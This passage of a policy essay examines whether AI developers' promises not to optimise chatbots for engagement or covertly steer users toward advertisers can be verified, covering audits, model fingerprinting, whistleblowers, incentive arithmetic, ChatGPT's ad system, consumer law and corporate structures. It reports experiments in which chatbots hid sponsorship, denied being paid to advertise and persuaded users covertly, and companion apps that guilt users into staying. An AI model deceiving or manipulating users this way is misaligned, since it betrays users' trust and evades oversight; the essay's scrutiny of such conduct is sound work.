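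This shows that a law can make large technology companies open their records to auditors, but it is less reassuring about the quality of the auditors' opinions. The Act does not say how to measure manipulation, and the companies choose and pay the auditors. The Act bans fees that depend on the result, limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with the same company, and restricts consulting work for that company. Gujarat set a much shorter limit on how long an auditor could serve a plant, and its auditors still filed false reports. The audit duty applies only to services that the European Commission has designated, and the Act's ban on manipulation was written for interfaces, so it would be hard to apply to the wording of a chatbot's replies.

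*The Governance Gap in Companion Chatbots*, by the advocacy group Fathom, proposes instead that the state set the outcomes it wants and license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to turn those outcomes into technical tests. For example, the state might require that a companion chatbot not measurably increase its users' emotional dependence over time or displace their real-world socialising. The verifiers would keep monitoring the product after approving it.

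Fathom acknowledges that there is no agreed measure of emotional dependence. It says verifiers should develop one, and that competition between them would raise standards. That could happen if the state checked the verifiers' work. But if companies could choose their verifier, they would have a strong incentive to pick the one with the easiest test, as the plants in Gujarat did. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

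A reader commenting on Fathom's essay argues that when outcomes are hard to measure, an overseer should monitor conduct instead. A verifier could check today whether a company uses session length to select its chatbot, without waiting for psychologists to agree on how to measure dependence. Companion apps would still need outcome tests, because their makers may openly aim for emotional attachment, and auditors checking their conduct would then find no broken promise.

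### Checking the model that people use

An audit is useful to customers only if it examined the product they use. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer can change a product's behaviour without altering the model's weights, by editing the system prompt, adjusting filters, adding memory or sending some requests to a different model. Some providers also switch to weaker or compressed models without notice when demand is high.

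One way to detect changes to a model after an audit is to take a fingerprint of it. During the audit, the company commits to a hash of the weights and the system prompt, and the auditor records how the model answers a secret set of prompts. The auditor later sends the same prompts from ordinary accounts, so the company cannot single them out. Suppose the audited model answers "yes" to one prompt 60 per cent of the time, and an altered model does so 50 per cent of the time. About 190 answers to that prompt would give the auditor an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Brundage and colleagues mention an early tool, stampr-AI, that looks for changes in such fingerprints.

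When a fingerprint changes, the auditor knows to go back and ask what the company altered, since the fingerprint alone can't show this and most updates are innocent. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit's certificate should lapse after any material change, though there is no agreed definition of "material". For a promise about engagement, a new reward signal or launch criterion would clearly count.

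Live experiments are harder to catch, because the company shows each version to only some users. If 1 per cent of accounts receive a version tuned for longer sessions, an auditor needs about 300 randomly assigned accounts for a 95 per cent chance that at least one gets it. Even 300 would not be enough if the company tried the version only on people who chat late at night. The auditor also needs the experiment log, which should list every version, its system prompt and the users who received it. If a test account receives a version that is missing from the log, that is a serious finding whatever the version does.

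Businesses that build on the model write their own system prompts, possibly many thousands in total. An auditor could sample these prompts, but one who found no problems in ChatGPT would still know little about a shop's assistant that runs on the same model.

### Whistleblowers

A company determined to cheat could keep a second experiment log hidden from auditors. At AAL-2, auditors assume the company is not actively deceiving them, so an employee may have to reveal the second log.

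In a close precedent, Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave journalists and regulators thousands of internal documents in 2021. Drawing on them, The Washington Post reported that in 2017 Facebook began giving emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like when ranking posts. This was in effect a training objective, and users could not have worked it out from their news feeds.

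Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels through which staff can report to auditors and, at the highest levels of assurance, rewards for reporting. A discussion draft from the US House of Representatives, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, puts independent verification and whistleblower protection in the same subtitle. The two complement each other, since an auditor who receives a tip knows which records to ask for and can check whether the employee has misunderstood them.

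Nobody can count on a whistleblower coming forward, though, and employees may have nothing to report if manipulation arises by accident. Whistleblowers are more useful when the promise is precise. An engineer who sees session length among the criteria for a launch knows that "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" is no longer true. With a vaguer promise, such as to help people thrive, the engineer would have only an opinion about whether it had been broken.

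## How revenue pulls against the promise

Auditors and whistleblowers deter a developer only if exposure would cost it more than the breach earns. Let G be the gain from breaking a promise, p the chance that outsiders find out, and L the loss if they do. A company that cared only about money would break its promise whenever

G > p × L

Suppose covert steering would earn a company $1 billion, and exposure would cost it $5 billion in lost customers, fines and legal bills. Keeping the promise is more profitable only if the chance of exposure is above 20 per cent, because a fifth of $5 billion is $1 billion. If the chance is 10 per cent, the expected loss is $500 million, and the company can expect to profit by breaking the promise.

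Outsiders can only guess at these numbers, and few managers would ask themselves the question so bluntly. The formula still helps show where a promise is weak. For example, even a huge penalty is a poor deterrent if a breach is very unlikely to be detected.

### What reputation and staff add

Reputation works mainly through L, most of which is future business. Suppose exposure would reduce a company's profit by $1 billion every year from then on. If the company discounts future profits at 10 per cent a year, that loss is worth $10 billion today, and a 10 per cent chance of exposure is enough to deter a breach that would gain it $1 billion. If it needs cash soon and discounts at 25 per cent, the same loss is worth $4 billion, and deterring the breach takes a 25 per cent chance of exposure. OpenAI may be closer to the second case. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business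 and Human Rights, 2026) reports that the company's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026.

Repeated dealing deters breaches less than one might expect. It works mainly by making L larger, because customers who leave take years of future payments with them. A company that steers users for years gives outsiders more chances to catch it, but it also collects the gain each year. If the yearly gain, the yearly chance of exposure and L all stay the same, a breach that is profitable in the first year is also profitable in the fifth.

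Staff dissent raises p. If 23 employees know about the steering and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one reveals it is about 21 per cent, just enough in the original example. With ten employees, it is under 10 per cent. Real employees don't act independently. They often own shares in the company and sign the same confidentiality terms, which can discourage them all from speaking, but one resignation can encourage others.

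### How advertising in ChatGPT works

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. They appear below answers for adults on the free plan and on Go, a low-priced subscription. According to its guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI shows no ads to people on the Plus, Pro and Business plans or to users it identifies as under 18.

OpenAI's system matches ads to the topic and apparent intent of the conversation. It also uses the ad's text, the page the ad links to, and "context hints", which are advertisers' descriptions of conversations where their product might be relevant. If users agree to personalisation, the system also draws on their past chats and the ads they have interacted with. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that if users decline, it uses only the current topic and a few signals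 such as general location and device type. Advertisers receive total views and clicks but have no access to conversations.

Advertisers can pay for views or for clicks, and OpenAI suggests an opening bid of $3 to $5 a click. It chooses between eligible ads using a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In a typical auction of this kind, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score. If a mattress shop bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4, it scores 2.0. A blanket maker that bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8 scores 2.4 and wins. The blanket maker pays $2.50 a click, the lowest price that would have matched the shop's score (2.0 ÷ 0.8).

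Advertisers can also have their campaigns optimised for conversions, such as purchases. OpenAI therefore runs a system that selects ads partly for their expected results, and its promise about answers depends on keeping that system separate from the model that writes the answers. OpenAI labels each ad "sponsored" and sets it apart on the screen, but users cannot check whether the underlying systems are separate. By contrast, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Google can show ads within AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, as well as above and below them.

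OpenAI's ad revenue has grown quickly. The company put it at an annualised $100 million in March, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*, and at $1 billion on 31 August, in its own *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October it had more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August, and offered ads in 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief put annualised ad revenue at $3 billion after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holiday period.

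These figures scale up recent sales to a full year, and sales in late November are unusually high. In April, OpenAI expected to earn $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, according to The Daily Upside. Even if ads had earned at the $2 billion rate from January to November and at the $3 billion rate all December, the total would be about $2.1 billion. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI projects $100 billion a year from ads by 2030.

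OpenAI's advertising rules have also changed. In *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, Southern (2026) counted four changes between March and August, the last of which admitted some health and finance advertisers. OpenAI still says its safeguards are designed to keep ads out of sensitive conversations, so the man who cannot sleep may not see one. The company had warned of such changes from the start. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's launch pledges reserved the right to add new "formats, objectives and buying models".

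### Who sees the ads

Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa discussed who sees these ads in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026), an article for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They had published a study of ChatGPT's ads with Ro Encarnación in August. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they set up 91 simulated accounts representing people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-ups. They collected 3,602 ads by 191 advertisers from more than 127,000 conversations.

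Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods saw more ads. Each extra $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing an ad by 0.98. If that pattern holds across a $50,000 gap, the richer account's odds are a little over a third of the poorer one's. The researchers found no significant effect of race, but their sample was too small to rule one out. They could not say why income mattered, though advertisers' choices or the simulated accounts' conversations might explain it.

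The study found that ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers, which supports OpenAI's account of the layout, but it could not show whether advertisers' money had influenced the answers. It also describes an early stage, when there were fewer than three ads per hundred conversations. By September, *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) was reporting far higher rates for some topics among US desktop users, though the two sources used different methods.

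### Changing the answer and prolonging the chat

Advertising money could change what ChatGPT recommends. It could also give OpenAI a reason to prolong conversations, because every extra answer is another place to put an ad. OpenAI could profit from longer use even if advertisers had no influence on ChatGPT's answers, so its separate statement about time spent matters.

For now, ads give developers a weaker reason to prolong conversations than critics tend to assume. In a working paper, Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze estimate that each free user brings in about $1 a year in ad revenue and costs about $5 in computing (described in Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*). On those averages, doubling use would add about $1 in revenue and $5 in costs per user. A long chat about loneliness probably loses money, although one about running shoes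 may not, and either could build a habit that later leads to a subscription.

OpenAI's projections imply revenue of about $40 per free user in 2030. If computing costs stay anywhere near $5 per user, longer conversations will be very profitable. Keeping its promise ("We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT") may therefore mean giving up little money in 2026 but a lot in 2030. Kydland and Prescott's model predicts that promises of this kind will fail.

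The pressure to change the answers comes sooner. Kaiser and Schulze found that in the United States a visit from a ChatGPT ad brought a shop $0.89 in revenue, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad. To match Google's rate of return, a ChatGPT click would have to cost about $0.26, but the largest account whose prices are public paid $1.72. Advertisers are unlikely to overpay this much for long. OpenAI can cut its prices or make the ads work better, most obviously by moving them into the answers.

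Kaiser and Schulze also used the country-by-country launch of ads to look for side effects. Unpaid visits from ChatGPT to shops fell by 6 to 8 per cent in countries that received ads, relative to the EU, which did not yet have them. Some users may have clicked an ad instead of a link in the answer, or taken their shopping questions elsewhere. OpenAI might also have changed how its answers link to shops. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the drop is a reason to look further but not evidence of a breach.

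### Whether users would notice

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that inferred each person's interests from their messages, picked a relevant product at random from a list of ten, and worked it into the reply as an ad. The 179 participants, who believed they were assessing the chatbot's personality, spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter. One group used a version without ads, another received unlabelled ads, and a third received the same ads with a "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply. Each version ran on either GPT‑3.5 or GPT‑4o.

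Between 67 and 88 per cent of people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link missed it, and only four people clicked it. People rated the GPT‑4o version with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than the ad-free version, partly because they mistook the product links for references. The chatbot said no when one participant asked whether it was being paid to advertise.

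In *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026), Tang and Shin say a chatbot's ads influenced people's product choices. Their experiment's only evidence for this is what participants reported, because nobody bought anything. Twenty-one people said they would act on the chatbot's suggestions, but some of them were in the group that saw no ads.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose one to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models of the time. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time.

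| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, listed first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Same, but told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. Hiding the intent roughly halved both the sponsor's gain over blind choice and detection. After the experiment, participants could swap their book for a dollar. Those the chatbot had persuaded kept their book about as often as everyone else, and only about 5 per cent of them changed their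 minds once they learned the truth.

If users cannot notice steering, their complaints add little to p. In the group with hidden persuasion, 14.6 per cent of people suspected some bias, but the paper's figures imply that about 12 per cent of those using the search page did too. People also suspect steering where nobody has shown any. In January, before the ad test had begun, Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) described rampant speculation about paid placements in ChatGPT's answers. A company that did sell placements could dismiss accurate complaints as more speculation.

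Systematic testers would detect steering more reliably than users, at least when it was strong. If sponsorship raised how often a chatbot recommended a product from 20 to 41 per cent, a researcher could detect the change with about 75 conversations with the sponsorship and 75 without. Detecting a rise from 20 to 21 per cent would take more than 25,000 of each. The researcher would also need to know when the sponsor was paying. A company that wanted to cheat would have good reason to keep the steering slight, and with a billion users a one-point shift could still be worth a great deal.

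### The case that incentives corrupt

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned on the day the company began testing ads. In an essay for The New York Times that week, she wrote that she expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but feared that later ones would not, because the company was building a business with strong reasons to override its own rules. She argued that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs partly because they thought it had no ulterior motive. She did not object to advertising as such, but she wanted OpenAI to consider other ways to pay for free access, such as charging businesses more, or to give outsiders binding control over how it used people's data. Her essay is a forecast, and she did not allege that OpenAI was already steering anyone covertly.

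Her comparison was with Facebook. In January 2018 Facebook changed its news feed to favour posts that prompted interaction between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as good for people's wellbeing and said he expected them to spend less time on the site. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing internal documents, that Facebook staff had found the new ranking rewarded outrage, and that Zuckerberg had resisted some proposed fixes because they might reduce interaction. Facebook may have been sincere in 2018, but once it had organised its product around a measure of interaction, it was reluctant to accept a correction that lowered that measure.

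WhatsApp's founders explained in 2012 why their messaging service did not sell ads, and they kept to that position when Facebook bought the company in 2014. Both had left by 2018, one of them after disagreements over how to make money from the service. In June 2025 Meta, formerly Facebook, announced ads in WhatsApp's Updates tab. Meta did this openly and kept ads out of private chats, so the case shows how a company can withdraw a promise but offers little evidence about secret breaches. Anthropic could likewise withdraw its pledge to keep Claude free of ads if its owners or finances changed.

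OpenAI was already under pressure to increase use before it sold any ads. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the head of ChatGPT had told staff the company faced intense competition and had set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. The goal doesn't contradict OpenAI's later statement about time spent, because it concerns how many people use ChatGPT each day rather than how long they use it. But it gives product teams a reason to ship whichever version brings people back.

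### The case that they need not

Trust is worth a lot of money to a company whose users ask it for advice. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026) gives OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion. If a scandal took 1 per cent off that, the owners would lose about $8.5 billion, so a 12 per cent chance of exposure would be enough to deter them from breaking the promise to gain $1 billion. If the scandal took off 5 per cent, a chance of about 2.3 per cent would be enough. OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public, which will probably make its owners more sensitive to scandal.

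But the gain from covert steering grows with the advertising business. Suppose steering would raise ad revenue by a tenth. If that revenue is $3 billion a year, the gain is $300 million, and with L at $5 billion, a 6 per cent chance of exposure is enough to deter the developer. If it is $100 billion, the gain is $10 billion a year, and with the same L even certain exposure would not be enough. L would presumably grow too, but nobody knows whether it would grow as fast.

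OpenAI defends ads mainly as a way to pay for access. Its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that keeping the free and Go plans fast and reliable takes heavy investment, which ads help to fund. This is a real benefit, since most of ChatGPT's users would otherwise have to pay or accept a weaker service. Fidji Simo, the executive who announced the plan, also argued that writing the principles before building the ad platform would align OpenAI's incentives with what people want. That is true only while the principles bind the company, which outsiders have to take on trust.

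OpenAI's ad format also counts in its favour. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, listing sponsored books first with neutral descriptions made little difference to what people chose. The effects were large when the model's replies included arguments for the sponsored books. A labelled box below an independent answer probably has only a mild influence, which may also be why advertisers get so little from it.

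Users can switch to a paid plan to avoid ads, which should make OpenAI more careful, but few seem likely to switch over ordinary ads. Of 409 users polled for Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, 83 per cent said they would stay on free services that introduced ads. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. People might react much more strongly to secret steering, as Tang and colleagues' participants did when they learned about the ads. Paying removes the ads but may not remove their influence. If the free and paid plans run the same model, a behaviour it learned to support advertising would reach subscribers too.

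### Subscriptions and companion apps

A developer that sells subscriptions instead of ads has no advertisers, which removes the most obvious reason for its model to recommend one blanket over another. Anthropic has used this difference in its marketing, including a Super Bowl commercial that said Claude would stay free of ads. Because the statement was so public, reversing it would be more embarrassing, which increases L somewhat.

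A company that sells subscriptions still earns more when customers stay longer. If 5 per cent of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for 20 months and, at $20 a month, pays $400. Cutting cancellations to 4 per cent raises those averages to 25 months and $500, a quarter more revenue from each customer. The increase is the same whether people stay because the assistant is useful or because they have come to depend on it.

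A subscription company has less reason to want long sessions, because each extra message costs it money and brings in no more revenue. Its ideal customer pays every month and uses the assistant little. The greater danger is therefore that the assistant will make customers uneasy about cancelling, rather than keep them up past midnight. Charging by usage, as developers do when businesses build on their models, rewards more and longer answers, though business buyers can at least compare the bill with the results.

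Users can push in the same direction. When OpenAI replaced its models with the cooler GPT‑5 in August 2025, a backlash led it to restore part of the old line-up within 24 hours, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* (2025). Users wanted GPT‑4o back, and OpenAI offered it first to paying subscribers. Some users may have had good reasons to prefer it, but the episode shows that a developer can lose customers by making a model less ingratiating, even with no advertiser involved.

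Companion apps are the extreme case because attachment is the product. The developer of a general assistant could stop encouraging dependence and still sell help with spreadsheets, but a companion that nobody missed would have few subscribers. G is then most of the company's income. L may also be small, since people attached to a chatbot are less likely to leave it over a news story about its training. These apps are widely used. NYU Stern's article cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72 per cent of American teenagers had tried AI companions and 52 per cent used them regularly.

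A company's business model doesn't fully determine how its app behaves, since De Freitas and colleagues found one wellbeing app that never pressed users to stay. But most companion app companies would work against their own sales by keeping a promise not to optimise for engagement, so an outsider should want much stronger evidence before believing that promise from them than from a company that sells coding tools.

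## Laws, contracts and company structures that make a breach costly

If keeping a promise costs a developer money, something outside the company has to make breaking it cost more. Consumer law can hold a company to its statements, and other laws forbid some manipulation even if the company promised nothing. A developer can also bind itself through its ownership, contracts or a deposit.

### False promises and the Facebook case

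Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money. Even a voluntary promise in a blog post can count as a deceptive claim.

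The FTC would have to show that OpenAI did optimise for time spent in ChatGPT before it could act against the company's statement "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". The agency can demand launch records and reward settings, which other outsiders rarely see. OpenAI could not rely on a private definition of "optimize", because the test is how an ordinary reader would understand the word. Vaguer promises would be harder for the FTC to attack, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to prefer them. A court might dismiss a promise to help people thrive as vague praise, and if a statement were about "intentions", the FTC would have to prove what the company had meant to do.

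The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, so Facebook paid no fine when it settled a case over its privacy practices. The FTC alleged that in 2009 Facebook had made public some information that users had marked as private, such as their lists of friends, and that it had shared personal information with advertisers after promising not to. The final order of 2012 banned Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required outside assessments for 20 years.

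Breaking an FTC order now carries a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken a 2012 order by misleading users about their control over their data, including what apps could collect through their friends. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue, ten years after the conduct that led to the 2012 order. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, and one of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it left the company's financial incentives unchanged.

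A developer can withdraw a promise about future models by telling users that it no longer applies. The FTC warned AI companies in 2024 that quietly rewriting their terms to cover data they already held could be deceptive, but section 5 of the FTC Act does not require companies to keep a promise forever. An FTC order, however, still binds a company that changes the promises on its website.

Only the FTC can enforce section 5, but the states have similar laws that their attorneys general can enforce, often with penalties for a first offence. Many of these laws also let consumers sue. A group of state Attorneys General (2025) wrote to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other developers in December about sycophancy, warning that the companies might be breaking laws on defective products as well as on deception. One of their 16 demands was that companies separate "revenue optimization from decisions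 about model safety".

The FTC has been studying companion chatbots since September 2025, when it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test for and limit harm, particularly to children. It does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported on 30 September that the agency had since opened a broader investigation. Two weeks later the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. That list does not include training for engagement, though the agency could add it.

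### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025 and does not depend on any promise. A regulator has to establish all of the following:

1. A company sold, supplied or used an AI system in the EU.
2. The system used subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
3. The techniques had the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
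4. Someone therefore made a decision they would not otherwise have made.
5. The decision caused significant harm to that person or to others, or was reasonably likely to.

The ban probably would not apply if an assistant secretly favoured a sponsor and talked the man who cannot sleep into buying the sponsor's blanket. Hiding the sponsor may well be a deceptive technique, and Salvi and colleagues' experiment suggests that such persuasion can change what people choose, but an unwanted blanket is hardly significant harm. A chatbot that encouraged a patient to take drugs, as the simulated therapist did, would be much more likely to meet the harm threshold.

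The Act can cover manipulation that nobody planned, despite the word "purposefully", because it applies to effects as well as aims. Its recitals (the explanatory text before the articles) say that a company need not have intended the harm. In its guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission recognises that a system can pick up manipulative techniques from its data or from human feedback, and it counts psychological and financial harm as well as physical harm. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which have yet to settle how much distortion is "material".

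National authorities enforce the ban and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Users can complain to those authorities, but the Act does not give them a right to damages. A developer cannot opt out, although legislators can change the law. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 dealt mainly with later rules for high-risk systems and did not change the wording of this ban.

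The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, published in July 2025. For the most capable models, it lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four risks that companies must assess and reduce, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code covers strategic attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Companies set their own thresholds for acceptable risk, so a developer could follow the code and still choose the version of its chatbot that people find hardest to stop using.

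### State laws on chatbots

American states have been more willing to regulate how chatbots treat individual users. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, which advises the state's legislature, counted around 100 bills in 34 states in 2026, 16 of which had become law by August (*AI Chatbots*, 2026). Most require chatbots to disclose regularly that they are not human and to direct people in crisis to help, and require operators to file safety reports. State attorneys general usually enforce them.

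Few of these provisions restrict engagement techniques as such. California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026 and became a model for several other states. An early version would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed that clause before the bill passed. JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support after changes made at the industry's request.

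SB 243 kept a requirement to remind minors to take a break every three hours. It also lets anyone injured by a violation sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But a user would have to show that the operator broke one of the law's remaining duties, and none of them forbids keeping an adult talking past midnight.

Washington's HB 2225, passed in 2026, goes further for minors by requiring operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques", including displays of loneliness or guilt when a minor tries to leave. Oregon's SB 1546 has similar protections for minors. Both laws take effect in January 2027 and allow private lawsuits. They would cover some of the farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps, but only when the user is a minor.

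Even strongly worded laws may be poorly enforced. JCOTS points to long lists of exemptions, undefined terms such as "reasonable efforts", and understaffed attorneys general's offices. No specialist agency exists to clarify the rules or oversee audits. Congress had passed no chatbot law by August, and one pending bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, would stop states from regulating the matters it covers.

### Chatbots as defective products

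Someone harmed by a chatbot can also sue its maker for defective design. They have to prove that the defect caused their injury, but generally not that the company intended to manipulate them, so these claims are well suited to manipulative behaviour that emerges from training by accident. If they win, the company has to pay damages, even if it had already withdrawn its promise not to build such behaviour.

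The leading ruling came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after long use of Character.AI. The federal judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output was protected speech. Her ruling let the case proceed without finding the app defective, and the parties settled before trial. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases involving companion platforms. Settlements compensate families but set no precedent on which designs are defective.

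Other cases may go further. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that it hooks minors with deceptive and addictive design. JCOTS also cites a California trial over social media addiction in which Instagram and YouTube were found liable in March 2026. But product claims work best for severe, visible injuries. Nobody is likely to sue over an extra 20 minutes of conversation a night, even if a million people lose that time.

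### Whether law can define manipulation

Critics of these laws argue that no legal definition can cover manipulation without also covering ordinary persuasion. A charity that shows donors a hungry child and a doctor who frightens a smoker with a picture of a diseased lung both use emotion to persuade, and most of us would defend both. A broad ban could let officials punish persuasion they dislike, or lead developers to make assistants that won't tell a user he drinks too much. In the United States, it might also violate the First Amendment. According to JCOTS, lawyers still dispute whether a chatbot's output is protected speech and whether users have a right to receive it.

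The EU deals with this by making significant harm a condition of its ban, and by stating in the Act's recitals that common and lawful advertising is not in itself prohibited. This protects the charity and the doctor, but it also permits the hidden blanket sponsor. Washington instead names particular tactics. This is close to JCOTS's advice to regulate design features rather than content, for example by requiring that leaving a chat be no harder than staying. With a list, developers know which tactics are prohibited, but a model trained to avoid those tactics may find others, as Williams and colleagues' booking assistant did.

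Deception law mostly avoids the problem of defining manipulation. A court can decide whether OpenAI optimises for time spent by comparing what the company has said with its records. This seems the best answer to the objection, but it works only against companies that have made a clear promise. Legislators could require every chatbot developer to declare whether it uses engagement measures in training or in choosing what to release, so that a false answer would itself be a violation. Developers would probably fight such a rule as compelled speech, as xAI has done with California's law on training data.

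### Ownership, contracts and bonds

Developers can also give somebody else power over their promises. These arrangements differ in who holds that power and how easily the company can take it back.

| Device | Who can enforce it | What they must show | What the company loses | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit status | Larger shareholders | Directors failed to balance profit with the stated benefit | Usually a court order, not a fine | Yes, by a shareholder vote |
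| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees | Nothing; they use their judgement | Directors can lose their seats | Yes, by a large majority of shareholders |
| OpenAI Foundation's control | The foundation; two state attorneys general for promises made to them | Nothing for the foundation; a broken promise for the states | Directors can lose their seats; possible court action | With difficulty |
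| Terms of use | Users, mostly in private arbitration | A broken term and a loss | Limited damages | Yes, with notice |
| Forfeitable bond | An independent trustee | The event named in the bond | The deposit | Only if the bond allows it |

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, which requires directors to weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' profits. In a private company, only shareholders with at least 2 per cent of the shares can sue to enforce that duty, so users cannot. The stated benefits are also so broad that a director could sincerely believe longer sessions serve them by paying for research that helps humanity. A company can also give up the status, as Elon Musk's xAI did in 2024.

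Anthropic's trust addresses the problem Kydland and Prescott described by giving power over later decisions to people who do not profit from them. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its board. But they can act only on what they know, and nothing in Anthropic's public description of the trust makes manipulation a reason to remove a director. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

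OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the operating company's directors and can replace them. Under the restructuring of October 2025, the foundation also received about a quarter of the company's shares, so it gains when advertising revenue rises. Largely the same people sat on both boards. OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, including one that directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' interests, on questions of safety and security. These commitments are stronger than a public promise alone because the attorneys general are outsiders with legal powers. It is much less clear whether tuning a chatbot for longer sessions counts as a safety question.

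Users' contracts with developers give them little recourse if a developer breaks a promise. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) describes terms of use as the contract that governs users' rights and welfare, and finds that none of four developers' websites named the person accountable for responsible AI. OpenAI's terms generally limit its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous year. OpenAI also presents the terms as the entire agreement, so a promise in a blog post is probably not part of the contract.

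A developer could write the promise into its terms of service, with a fixed payment for breach. Five dollars for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would come to $6 billion. Courts may refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment rather than a fair estimate of the loss, so the developer would have to justify the figure. Business customers have more bargaining power and could refuse to sign without a warranty and a right to inspect records.

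A bond is a stronger commitment because the company hands over the money in advance. In the earlier example, a 10 per cent chance of exposure made the expected loss only half the $1 billion gain. Adding a $5 billion bond would make the expected loss equal to the gain. If the deposit earned 4 per cent a year and the company could have earned 10 per cent elsewhere, the bond would cost it $300 million a year. Raising the chance of exposure to 20 per cent would also make the expected loss equal to the gain, without any bond, so better auditing may be cheaper.

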